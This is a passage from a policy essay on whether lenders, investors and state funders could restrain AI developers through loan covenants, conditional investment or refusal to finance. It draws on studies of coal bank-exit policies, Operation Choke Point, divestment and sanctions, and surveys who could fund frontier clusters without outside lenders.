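Suppose Marlow fails an audit after two years. It has made every payment, still owes $6 billion, and has pledged chips that would sell for $4 billion. The loan is non-recourse.

If the lenders demand repayment and Marlow can't raise the money, they sell the chips and lose $2 billion. If they wait, Marlow will probably keep paying. Even if its AI later causes a disaster, the lenders can still sell the chips, and they would lose no more than $2 billion as long as the price holds. Demanding repayment makes financial sense only if a disaster could also destroy the value of the chips, for example because the government seized the cluster. The lenders would then lose the whole $6 billion, so they would lose less on average by demanding repayment only if they put the chance of that above one in three.

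If Marlow can borrow elsewhere, the lenders lose nothing by calling the default, because the new lender repays them in full. But Marlow then keeps its chips, so the lenders can enforce the covenant cheaply only when doing so doesn't stop Marlow.

Marlow might replace the loan with one that had no safety covenant before its lenders acted. Under CoreWeave's terms for DDTL 5.0, the charge for early repayment during the third year is 1 percent. For Marlow, that would be $60 million, about seven weeks of interest.

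Lenders who wanted to keep the covenant could make it as hard to waive as a cut in the interest rate, which normally needs the consent of every affected lender. One committed lender could then block a waiver, although many loan contracts let the borrower replace a lender that holds out. Lenders could also use a milder penalty, such as a cash trap like CoreWeave's, which would hurt Marlow without forcing them to sell any chips.

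Charging a higher interest rate for missed safety targets would be far too weak a penalty to change a training schedule. Some companies have loans whose rates rise if they miss environmental targets, commonly by a few hundredths of a percentage point. An increase of 0.05 points would cost Marlow $4 million a year on $8 billion of debt.

The covenant would have more force if Marlow's guarantor required it, because Marlow could replace a lender more easily than a guarantor. It would have the most force if every lender required it.

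### How SoftBank and Microsoft changed OpenAI

Investors have already changed how a leading AI laboratory is run, though not for the sake of safety.

In the spring of 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. The law and OpenAI's own rules limited what investors could earn. SoftBank paid the first part soon after signing, but most of the money was due around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured its business by December 31, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest.

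SoftBank attached its condition to money it had not yet paid, set a deadline, and chose an event that anyone could verify. Few other investors could have replaced $20 billion within months. A funder could do the same for safety, for instance by paying the second half of an investment only after an independent body issues a safety certificate.

The condition required something OpenAI's managers already wanted to do, which was to restructure. They would resist a condition that slowed them down, and might look for another investor before accepting it. SoftBank also didn't get everything investors had hoped for. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI left its nonprofit in control of the new company, so public officials had more say than the funder on that point.

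In November 2023, investors helped reverse the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive. The directors dismissed him on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, who had no vote. Five days later, Altman was back and most of those directors were leaving the board.

Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion. Semafor reported at the time that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion commitment, and that much of the commitment was for cloud computing instead of cash. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so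 the staff stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI fell apart.

None of these investors had a contractual right to reinstate Altman. They succeeded because the employees also wanted him back and Microsoft could offer those employees jobs and computers. An investor that wanted to slow OpenAI down would have had neither advantage. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem. It could appoint a board that delayed a profitable model, but it might not be able to keep the staff.

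### What investors have asked for

Investors who raise AI safety with companies mostly ask for policies and information. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social issues, coordinates a coalition of 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets, according to its *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025). In the coalition's first phase, from 2022 to 2024, 19 of the 44 companies it approached published new AI principles. Some might have done so anyway, and a company can publish principles without changing what it builds. The coalition now also asks how companies put their principles into practice.

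Abrams, of the investor network PRI, suggests that investors start by asking companies which AI systems they use, who on the board is responsible and how they monitor risks. These are questions for existing shareholders to ask, and none of them makes funding conditional on the answers.

Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, found the same gap at PRI's conference in October, where he heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what they should say. He co-directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's Silicon Boundaries project, which aims to identify the points at which AI's harm to society outweighs its benefits. The project offers investors fifteen questions on which they might reasonably disagree, including whether developers should slow down and whether they should accept independent audits. Caldecott says few investors have worked out a position and fewer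 have written one down. Investors need a position before they can write it into a contract, and Caldecott notes that written beliefs could guide which fund managers an investor hires and what it tells them to do.

The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* also gives investors a financial reason to care about AI safety. If AI did enough harm, governments might restrict it, and data centers and AI companies could then lose much of their value. The project calls this the "Silicon Bubble". But it also counts too little use of AI as a cost, because capital built for greater use would be wasted. A lender could take this as a reason to finance AI more carefully or to encourage borrowers to use more of their capacity.

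SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, came closest to asking funders to withhold money. On October 21, 2026, it wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, asking them to postpone Anthropic's share sale, according to its campaign page, *Artificial Intelligence*. On November 10, it urged investors to be cautious about the sale. It criticized Anthropic's operations and governance, but the sale went ahead.

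The banks were in a poor position to say no. The Business Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reported that the 22 underwriters earned more than half a billion dollars, and that Anthropic told some of them to put no more than four bankers on the deal. Some complained in private, but they and the investors seemed to have little choice but to go along.

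Later in November, SOC filed shareholder proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle each to report how much revenue its AI products earn and how much it would need for a competitive return. A company that had to publish poor figures might build less, but the proposals would affect careful and careless developers in the same way.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask more of investors than these campaigns do. They want investors to ask every laboratory they own three questions: who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. Investors would publish which laboratories had answered, vote accordingly and, if necessary, refuse to provide money. Funds, insurers, cloud companies and customers would make outside supervision a condition of doing business. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this would bind only willing laboratories,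 since an unwilling one could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move its work abroad. They think lasting control would need a law.

### Would funders want to use this power?

Frontier clusters are so large that a few funders can matter a great deal, as Pimco did at Meta's Hyperion site. Lenders already collect customer contracts and data center leases, and adding an auditor's certificate would cost little compared with a loan of several billion dollars.

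A lender has less to gain from speed than a shareholder does. If Marlow's next model beats every rival, the lender still gets only its 7 percent, while a shareholder's stake might double. If the model causes a disaster, both could lose everything they put in. Lenders should therefore be more willing to trade some speed for safety, as long as Marlow earns enough to repay them.

Some shareholders have also said they could accept a slower pace. Existing investors in Anthropic argued in September that a more gradual rollout would not hurt near-term earnings because customers already wanted more of its current products, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. Venture capital backers said clear governance policies would protect the company from legal and operational trouble. They were about to sell shares to the public, so they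 had reason to play down concerns about both earnings and legal or operational trouble.

Others saw a slowdown as a threat. After Amodei called for one in September, the asset manager Invesco told clients that a real slowdown would weaken one of the two main sources of demand for computing, and that data center owners and equipment makers might suffer. It expected the episode to pass within weeks. A slowdown would also hurt anyone who had lent against chips, because rents and resale prices depend on that demand. Even a chip lender that doesn't care whether Marlow wins the race therefore has an interest in the race continuing.

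Large investors also feared missing out on AI and saw Anthropic as one of the few ways to invest in it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). The Business Times' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* described investors who pressed the company for a lower valuation and waited for October's revenue figures, but it mentioned no demands about safety.

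Funders would also struggle to judge how dangerous a model is. In June 2026, Amazon reportedly told the White House about a flaw in one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them too, and dozens of security executives signed a letter about the dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon knows far more about AI than a pension fund does, yet some analysts suspected its motives because it also sells competing models. If specialists disagree about a single flaw, a credit officer is unlikely to overrule Marlow's engineers.

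Lenders would have even less information, since their records need not show what the chips are training. The auditor's certificate would fill this gap only for the facts on its list.

Large investors with shares in almost every company have the strongest reason to care about harm to others. Caldecott calculates that seven companies closely tied to AI make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, a common benchmark for global shares. A pension fund that owns the index would gain if those companies raced ahead, but an AI disaster that damaged the wider economy would hurt the other four fifths of its portfolio. The fund's shareholder votes are among the weakest ways to influence those companies, while the lenders who can withhold the next payout have much narrower interests.

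Pension funds also invest in the private credit funds that make these loans, and they could ask those funds to include safety terms. This idea has received little attention. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews, but it concentrates on publicly traded shares because most participants worked in that area.

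### Could a funder legally refuse?

A fund manager has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put its clients' interests before its own. American law requires the managers of most private pension plans to act solely in the interest of the plans' members. A manager may turn Marlow down because a disaster could wipe out the investment. But if it refuses a profitable loan only to protect the public, members who had not asked it to do so could complain that it used their money for its own cause. In January 2025, a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting BlackRock's environmental and social goals influence its employees' retirement plan. He later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss.

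Fiduciary duty can also favor caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a trustee who ignored a publicly known risk cannot later claim that nobody knew. This argument is most persuasive when the risk could reduce the value of the investment itself.

Antitrust law limits lenders' freedom to refuse loans jointly. Each lender may normally decide on its own whether to deal with Marlow, and the banks in one loan may negotiate its terms as a group. But an agreement among competing lenders never to finance Marlow could be an illegal boycott, even if they meant well. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production, and in August 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Lenders have reason to fear a similar lawsuit over AI.

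A public standard would reduce that danger. If an independent body published its safety criteria, each lender could adopt them without making an agreement with the others. Ball similarly argues that laboratories risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and so need a government or private intermediary. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a binding stop on training should start only after a set number of laboratories have signed up. Lenders could not safely copy that design, because an agreement among competitors to act once enough of them had joined is the kind that attracts antitrust lawsuits.

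Banks are also limited by an executive order on "fair banking" that President Trump signed on August 7, 2025. The order condemns Operation Choke Point, an earlier federal campaign that pressed banks to drop certain lawful businesses. It also condemns banks that restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because they disfavor its lawful business for political reasons. It directs regulators to look for past cases and to stop treating reputational damage as a separate risk in their supervision of banks. It calls for banks to judge each customer individually, on objective evidence of risk.

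Under that order, a bank would be safer refusing Marlow over a specific danger to repayment, such as a likely lawsuit or government-ordered shutdown, than over a general belief that companies are building AI too fast. A bank would have a stronger defense if it applied the same audit requirement to every developer and explained how that requirement affected repayment. But because Trump opposes slowing AI development, regulators might treat even a careful safety refusal as political.

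The order instructs federal agencies and relies mainly on bank regulators to enforce it. Much of the money for AI chips comes from private credit funds and insurers, which those regulators do not supervise, so these funders would probably be freer than a bank to turn Marlow away.

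## Has withholding finance restrained other industries?

Banks made it harder for some coal companies to borrow by refusing to lend to them, and those companies closed some power plants sooner. In most other cases where banks or investors withdrew by choice, someone else supplied the money. Governments have had more success when they required banks to refuse and punished those that lent anyway, although some borrowers still got around the rules.

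### Coal

Coal should be one of the easiest industries for lenders to restrain, because mines and power plants are expensive, run for decades and depend on debt that banks either provide themselves or sell to investors. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, reasoned that if refusing finance worked in any industry, it would work in coal.

Green and Vallee found 82 banks that announced limits on financing coal between 2014 and 2021. These banks had previously supplied about 60 percent of the industry's debt. Some limits were much stricter than others. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out financing new coal plants and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays, a British bank, also stopped financing expansions and began dropping companies that earned more than half of their revenue from coal, a limit due to fall to 10 percent by 2030. Green and Vallee scored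 each policy by the fraction of a standard list of coal deals that it would forbid. MUFG scored 0.14 and Barclays scored 0.93.

Green and Vallee then compared these scores with the borrowing of 486 coal companies from 2005 to 2021. They measured how much each company had relied on each bank in 2009–2013, before the policies existed, because a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead if banks had dropped companies that were shrinking anyway. A company that had raised half its debt through Barclays and half through a bank with no policy would have an exposure of about 0.47 once Barclays' policy took full effect. The study compared companies of similar size, and companies in the same country, that had different exposures.

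Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between companies, raised 20 percent less debt per year. They did not make up the difference by turning to other banks or selling shares.

The 20 percent figure should be read with caution because Green and Vallee used logarithms, which give great weight to years in which a company borrowed nothing. A more direct measure shows a smaller effect. The same difference in exposure made a company 3.2 percentage points less likely to borrow at all in a given year, a drop of 5.6 percent from the usual rate. Companies that still borrowed did not borrow detectably less.

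After 2015, power plants whose owners had one standard deviation more exposure to bank exit policies were 41 percent more likely to close in any given year. If 20 of every 1,000 plants would otherwise have closed, for example, that increase would raise the number to about 28. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of carbon dioxide emissions, but the later journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons.

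Borrowing fell mainly among mining companies, but the facilities that closed were power plants. Green and Vallee suggest that electricity companies could still borrow to replace coal with something cleaner. That is plausible, but it makes the link between a lost loan and a closed plant less direct.

### Who replaced the banks?

Most other researchers have found that new lenders take over. In *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), LSE law professor Alperen Gözlügöl writes that only a minority of studies find a real squeeze on borrowers. When Australian banks stopped financing coal, Japanese and Chinese lenders replaced them. A new lender normally worries that the old bank dropped a borrower because of some hidden problem, but it has much less reason to worry if the bank has left the whole industry.

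Private credit funds also lent to coal companies as banks pulled back, but they charged high interest. The Australian miner Whitehaven Coal borrowed $1.1 billion from 17 private credit lenders and one bank to buy two mines, according to *Australian coal miners woo private capital as banks get leery*. It pays 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate, according to InvestmentNews' *Private credit is filling fossil fuels void left by banks*. That is about $70 million a year in interest above the benchmark.

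Bank financing for coal has hardly changed worldwide. The German campaign group Urgewald tracked 650 banks and counted $132 billion of coal loans and underwriting in 2022 and $130 billion in 2024, according to Axios' *Global financial industry retreat from coal hasn't cut its funding* (2025). Chinese sources provided $248 billion of the $385 billion total from 2022 to 2024. Some Western banks have also relaxed their limits. InvestmentNews' *Banks pour $385B into coal since COP26* reports that in late 2023 Bank of America replaced its promise not to finance new mines for the thermal coal that power plants burn with a requirement for extra checks.

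Construction of new coal plants outside China, however, has fallen. Companies began building 3.7 gigawatts in 2023, compared with an average of 16 gigawatts a year from 2015 to 2022, according to the World Resources Institute's *Unloading Coal Exposure*. Bank refusals may have contributed, but cheaper gas and renewable power also gave companies reasons to stop building.

Gözlügöl thinks some studies of coal may find little substitution between lenders because the industry was losing its market. When that happens, every lender becomes wary at once, so a company that loses one struggles to find another. Where demand stays strong, Gözlügöl expects other lenders to step in. Demand for AI computing was still strong in 2026, so on this argument AI developers would find new lenders more easily than coal companies did.

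### Operation Choke Point

In 2013, the US Department of Justice began pressing banks to drop customers in lawful but controversial businesses, including firearms dealers, tobacco sellers and online gambling companies. It sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors between February and August. After lawsuits and criticism from Congress, the department ended the campaign in 2017.

The campaign pressured only some banks, in a pattern that looks close to random, so researchers could compare the two groups. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million from large banks, covering 5,670 affected firms from 2012 to 2016. It compares firms of similar size in the same industry and state whose banks came under pressure at different times or never did.

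The targeted banks did what the department wanted, cutting the credit they offered to small and medium-sized firms in these industries by almost 10 percent. They did not cut credit to large firms. A firm's chance of losing a relationship with a bank was 4.8 percent in a typical quarter, and it rose by 4.5 percentage points if the bank was targeted.

The firms turned to banks outside the campaign, forming relationships with them at a 74 percent higher rate. On average, their total credit, interest rates, profits and investment did not change. Small firms had to accept shorter loans and pledge collateral more often, and those already carrying a lot of debt lost a modest amount of credit.

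The difference from coal is probably how many lenders refused. Green and Vallee note that most coal lending came from banks that adopted limits, whereas Operation Choke Point reached only some banks. Sachdeva and colleagues say it is unclear what would have happened if the government had pressed every regulated bank, because foreign banks and nonbank lenders might have filled the gap.

Their loans were also much smaller than a loan for an AI cluster, with a median of about $6 million, which a single bank can easily provide. Marlow, the invented developer, needs $8 billion, so it would have far fewer other lenders to turn to if several large ones refused. Sachdeva and colleagues also left out payday lenders, which were among the campaign's main targets, because few of them borrowed from the banks in the data.

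### What selling shares does to a company

Investors can also try to punish a company by selling its shares, but this hurts the company only if the share price falls far enough to make issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated how large this effect would be for American companies that investors consider harmful, which the paper calls "dirty".

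They need three numbers. Investors who avoid dirty companies hold less than 2 percent of the wealth in the American stock market. About a quarter of companies are dirty. The shares of dirty and clean companies also tend to rise and fall together, which they measure as a correlation. The following simplified version assumes a correlation of 0.93 and a market that pays investors 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment:

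1. Investors with 2 percent of the wealth sell their dirty shares. The other 98 percent now have to hold all of them, about 2 percent more than before.
2. Dirty shares make up a quarter of the market, so the extra shares equal about 0.5 percent of each remaining investor's portfolio.
3. The remaining investors pay for them by selling clean shares to the investors who left. Because the two kinds of shares behave so similarly, the swap adds little risk. The part of the dirty shares' risk that clean shares cannot match is 1 − 0.93², or about 13.5 percent. That leaves extra risk equal to about 0.07 percent of the portfolio.
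4. If dirty shares are about as risky as the whole market, investors want 0.07 percent of the 6 points as compensation. That is about 0.004 percentage points a year.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the extra return at 0.0044 percentage points. It equals 6 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.93²) × q / (1 − q), where q is the share of wealth whose owners refuse to hold dirty companies.

| Share of wealth that refuses | Extra return investors want | Yearly cost on $10 billion of shares |
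|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.004 points | $0.4 million |
| 30 percent | 0.09 points | $9 million |
| 50 percent | 0.20 points | $20 million |
| 80 percent | 0.81 points | $81 million |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially conscious investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. Even with the investment industry's high estimate of how much money follows social criteria, targeted companies' cost of capital rises by only 0.08 percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. Consistent with this, a company's share price hardly moved when a stock index for socially responsible companies added or dropped it.

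The calculation assumes a large public market where buyers can easily swap one company's shares for another's, so it fits Alphabet better than a private developer that needs $50 billion from a few dozen investors. Green and Vallee also note that researchers still disagree about whether investors who avoid certain industries have affected share prices.

The best-known campaign of this kind was against apartheid in South Africa. In the 1980s, American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business there. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan studied the campaign in 1999 and found a negligible effect on the companies' value.

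Banks hurt South Africa's government much more quickly, because so much of the country's foreign debt was due within a year. In the summer of 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Within about a month, the government had suspended repayments on much of that debt. Chase said it was protecting its own money, so this was a credit refusal.

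### When the law makes every bank refuse

Sanctions remove the lender's choice. The US Treasury keeps a list of people, companies and governments that Americans may not do business with. Banks, investment funds and insurers can all face penalties for breaking the rule, even unknowingly.

Withholding finance helped restrain Iran's oil industry. Under American law from 2012, foreign banks that handled significant oil payments for Iran's central bank could lose their accounts in the United States, and with them easy access to dollars. Any bank that replaced one that had withdrawn therefore risked its whole international business. The European Union banned imports of Iranian oil and forced SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions, to disconnect many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.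 The banking rules were only part of the cause, because the European import ban also cut sales. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions.

Banks had good reason to take the threat seriously. In 2014, BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion.

Iran still got some of its money out. Turkey paid for Iranian oil and gas through Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, and sanctions restricted how Iran could use the money. According to American prosecutors, the gold trader Reza Zarrab used it to buy gold, which he exported for Iran's benefit. When the United States tightened its rules on gold, the scheme switched to faking sales of food, a trade the sanctions allowed. Prosecutors put the total at about $20 billion. Zarrab pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a New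 York jury convicted one of the bank's deputy general managers. Halkbank denied wrongdoing. Evading the rules required a willing bank, false documents and a government that did not stop it, and arranging all that is much harder than finding another lender.

To combat money laundering, the US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report suspicious payments to the government. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank that wants the law reformed, criticizes it for having "deputized financial institutions as law enforcement investigators". The law generally lets banks decide whether to keep a customer, but banks that fail to monitor customers properly can face large penalties. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

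### Would a refusal work as well against AI clusters?

No law requires lenders to refuse loans to a dangerous AI developer. The closest example is the American chip license rule of November 2026, after which several lenders in Asia delayed or dropped loans within about a week. A law could forbid anyone to finance a large cluster without a safety certificate. Like sanctions, it could cover private credit funds and insurers, and lenders would not need to make an agreement among themselves that might break antitrust law. For now, the fair-banking order discourages American banks from refusing loans.

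AI developers also have many possible lenders. The private credit funds that replaced banks at Whitehaven already lend against chips, and investors wanted more of SpaceX's notes than were available. Governments that want their own AI industry might also provide money. A very large loan is harder to replace than the loans in the Choke Point study, but a borrower as strong as SpaceX might only have to pay a higher interest rate. Whitehaven's spread was 4.25 percentage points higher than the one CoreWeave paid on its Meta-backed loan. On Marlow's $8 billion, that difference would cost $340 million a year, which probably wouldn't stop Marlow.

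Green and Vallee also expected refusals to matter less to companies that can pay from their own earnings, though they did not test this directly. The hyperscalers, which own many of the largest clusters, are in that position.

The short life of AI chips could strengthen or weaken lenders' power to restrain a borrower. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, and its owner may need to borrow many times to repair it or replace old debt, so a bank that stops lending can affect a plant that opened decades earlier. A chip loan usually lasts about five years, and the borrower pays it down steadily. Once Marlow has its chips, it doesn't need to borrow again to keep them running, so a lender that turns against Marlow in the third year can't stop it by refusing to refinance.

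But Marlow will need new chips after about five years, or sooner if it wants to stay at the frontier. At today's prices, replacing the computing hardware in its $10 billion cluster would cost $6.8 billion. Lenders would therefore have chances to refuse much more often than with a power plant, but each refusal would affect only the next cluster. They would also have to act much faster than the coal banks did. Green and Vallee measured effects that built up over about six years after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. In that time, Marlow could buy a cluster, train several generations of models on it, repay the loan and replace the chips.

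Coal companies are also easier to identify. Green and Vallee used Urgewald's list of 935 companies, which includes any company that gets at least 20 percent of its revenue or power from coal. A bank can check that share against a company's accounts. A large AI site is just as visible, but chips that train a dangerous model look the same as chips that answer customers' questions.

A rule based on revenue, like Barclays' rule for coal, would miss some of the most important developers, including Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. It would cover Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn most of their money from AI models. In the coal study, exposed companies that specialized in coal cut their borrowing more than diversified ones. Lenders using a similar rule for AI could restrict the specialists while Google kept building.

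## Who could build a dangerous AI system without outside lenders?

Alphabet and the Chinese government could each pay for a frontier cluster without private lenders. A small group could not, but it might not need a frontier cluster to build a dangerous system, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Lenders have the most power over neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

| Type of actor | Example | What it needs outside money for | Who could stop it by refusing |
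|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich technology company | Alphabet | Building at its present speed | Nobody, though lenders could slow it |
| Listed developer | Anthropic | Commitments after 2027 | Buyers of new shares, if nearly all refused |
| Company with one very rich owner | SpaceX; DeepSeek in its early years | Whatever the owner can't or won't pay | The owner, and other funders once the plans outgrow the owner's money |
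| State or sovereign fund | China; MGX of Abu Dhabi | Little, for a large state | The government itself |
| Heavily indebted neocloud | CoreWeave | Every new cluster | Its lenders, unless a strong customer supports the loan |
| Small or covert group | The hackers known as GTG-1002 | Little, if it uses someone else's model | No funder |

### Companies that can do without lenders

Alphabet spent only $9.1 billion more than its business brought in during the third quarter of 2026, so a refusal by every lender would slow it somewhat. Anthropic has more than three times the cash it needs for its commitments through September 2027, so investors could not stop it before then.

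A government could build a dangerous AI system without outside lenders. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to Fable returned on July 1. Having raised $65 billion only weeks earlier did not protect Anthropic from the order. The order restricted access to the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

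A very rich owner can replace some outside funders, but most large fortunes consist of shares, which the owner has to sell or borrow against. When Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, he sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares that year, and banks lent about $13 billion. The buyers of those shares were investing in a carmaker and had no reason to ask what he would do with the money, so an owner could pay for a cluster in the same way without those investors ever considering it. But SpaceX's reported 2027 plan for its Colossus sites would cost about twelve times what Musk raised from Tesla shares in 2022, so SpaceX still needs lenders.

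DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, needed less money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it had no outside investors in its first years. In May 2026, a Chinese state fund planned to lead an investment of 3–4 billion yuan (roughly $440–590 million) in DeepSeek, according to Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026). At American prices, that investment would pay for fewer than 10,000 current chips.

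At the other extreme, CoreWeave could by November expand cheaply only where a customer such as Meta made the loan safe. If lenders refused that kind of loan too, CoreWeave would soon stop growing, and developers that rent from it would have to look elsewhere for computing capacity.

A general loss of confidence would also affect the developers. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading laboratories commercially fragile because they depend on continued market support. They expect that if a laboratory failed, another company would probably buy it, and that the pace of its work would change.

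### Chinese state money

China's government pays for AI through investment funds, government bonds and state-owned banks. Its national AI fund, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). Wei Wei, a senior official at the industry ministry, said in October 2026 that the fund had invested in a batch of projects, but he did not name the companies or give the amounts, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026).

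Other state funds are much larger but cover more than AI. Exame lists a fund of up to 1 trillion yuan (about $147 billion) for technology start-ups, which the government announced in 2025, and a 344 billion yuan semiconductor fund from 2024.

The biggest plan is for data centers. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. State telecoms companies, including China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the sites, and at least 80 percent of the components, including the AI chips, would have to come from Chinese suppliers. The government would raise the money through state investment funds and state debt, including special bonds that run for more than ten years, according to a summary on the Russian trade site MForum.ru, *Китай готов вложить в ИИ еще $295 млрд в ближайшие 5 лет* (2026). The total excludes spending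 by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

The plan comes to about $59 billion a year. That is 8 percent of the $725 billion that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon together planned to spend in 2026, but more than the price of Colossus 2.

Beijing also directs bank credit. The state controls the largest banks, and the central bank can lend to them at low interest rates if they pass the money on to industries the government has chosen. In May 2025, the central bank raised the limit on one such program, for technology companies and equipment upgrades, from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan. Earlier that year, Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies across the AI supply chain. These totals include funding for many businesses that will never train a model.

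A lender's refusal matters less in such a system, because the state may accept losses that a private lender would not. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or gave up their registration in two years, which many Chinese investors take as a sign of a bubble. Wang thinks it is more likely a sign of industrial policy at work, as with solar panels and electric vehicles, two other priority industries that received state money. Most of these companies were probably small, and their failure suggests that the state does not rescue everyone.

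If Beijing decided a developer was dangerous, it could tell all the state banks and funds to refuse the developer funding at once. Western lenders have no comparable way to act together. But the refusal would be the government's decision, and the government could also order the developer to stop.

Chips probably limit China more than money does. American export controls restrict its access to the most advanced chips, and the 80 percent rule would make the new data centers depend on what Huawei and other Chinese suppliers can produce. At Epoch AI's price, $295 billion would pay for nearly eight gigawatts of IT power, but China might get less computing power per gigawatt.

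### MGX and the Gulf

A sovereign fund invests a government's money, usually for profit and sometimes also for strategic reasons. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm established in 2024, is close to being one. Its partners are Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign fund, and G42, an AI and cloud company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser.

On July 1, 2026, MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, which had already invested in 14 companies, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). The fund backs several rival developers. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* (2026) reports that MGX took part in xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, co-led an Anthropic round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and joined Anthropic's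 next round in May.

The whole fund would pay for one site the size of Colossus 2. MGX plans to spend about $10 billion a year, enough for one cluster like that of Marlow, the hypothetical developer, so it matters most when it invests with others. In October 2025, it joined BlackRock's infrastructure arm and others in a deal of about $40 billion to buy Aligned Data Centers, which builds and runs sites for other companies.

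MGX is also building a campus near Paris, in a consortium that includes Nvidia, the French developer Mistral AI and the state investment bank Bpifrance. The first plan was for 1.4 gigawatts. If that is IT power, the campus would cost about $53 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, more than MGX's whole fund. Backing from a chipmaker and two governments may give Mistral access to a cluster that ordinary lenders would not have financed on Mistral's own credit.

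MGX could try to restrain a developer by attaching safety conditions to a large investment, as SoftBank attached a restructuring condition to its money for OpenAI, but there is no published account of MGX doing so. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that the emirate relied on outside investors for the first time. Those investors came for returns from AI, and would probably object if MGX gave up a profitable deal to protect the public.

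Like China, the Gulf states need chips as well as money. The UAE needs American licenses to import Nvidia's best chips in large numbers, so the US government has more power over a frontier cluster in Abu Dhabi than any lender does. Most other governments could not build a frontier cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and conclude that training at the leaders' pace is out of reach for nearly every other state.

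### What American investment rules reach

The United States already forbids some American investment in foreign AI developers with ties to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) sets out the rules, which took effect in January 2025 and also cover semiconductors and quantum computing.

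For AI, the rules depend on a model's purpose and how much computing went into training it. Pillsbury, a law firm, gives the main limit as 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. An American may not buy a stake in a Chinese company that develops a model above those limits, or one intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. Above 10²³ operations but below those limits, the investor only has to notify the Treasury, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs.

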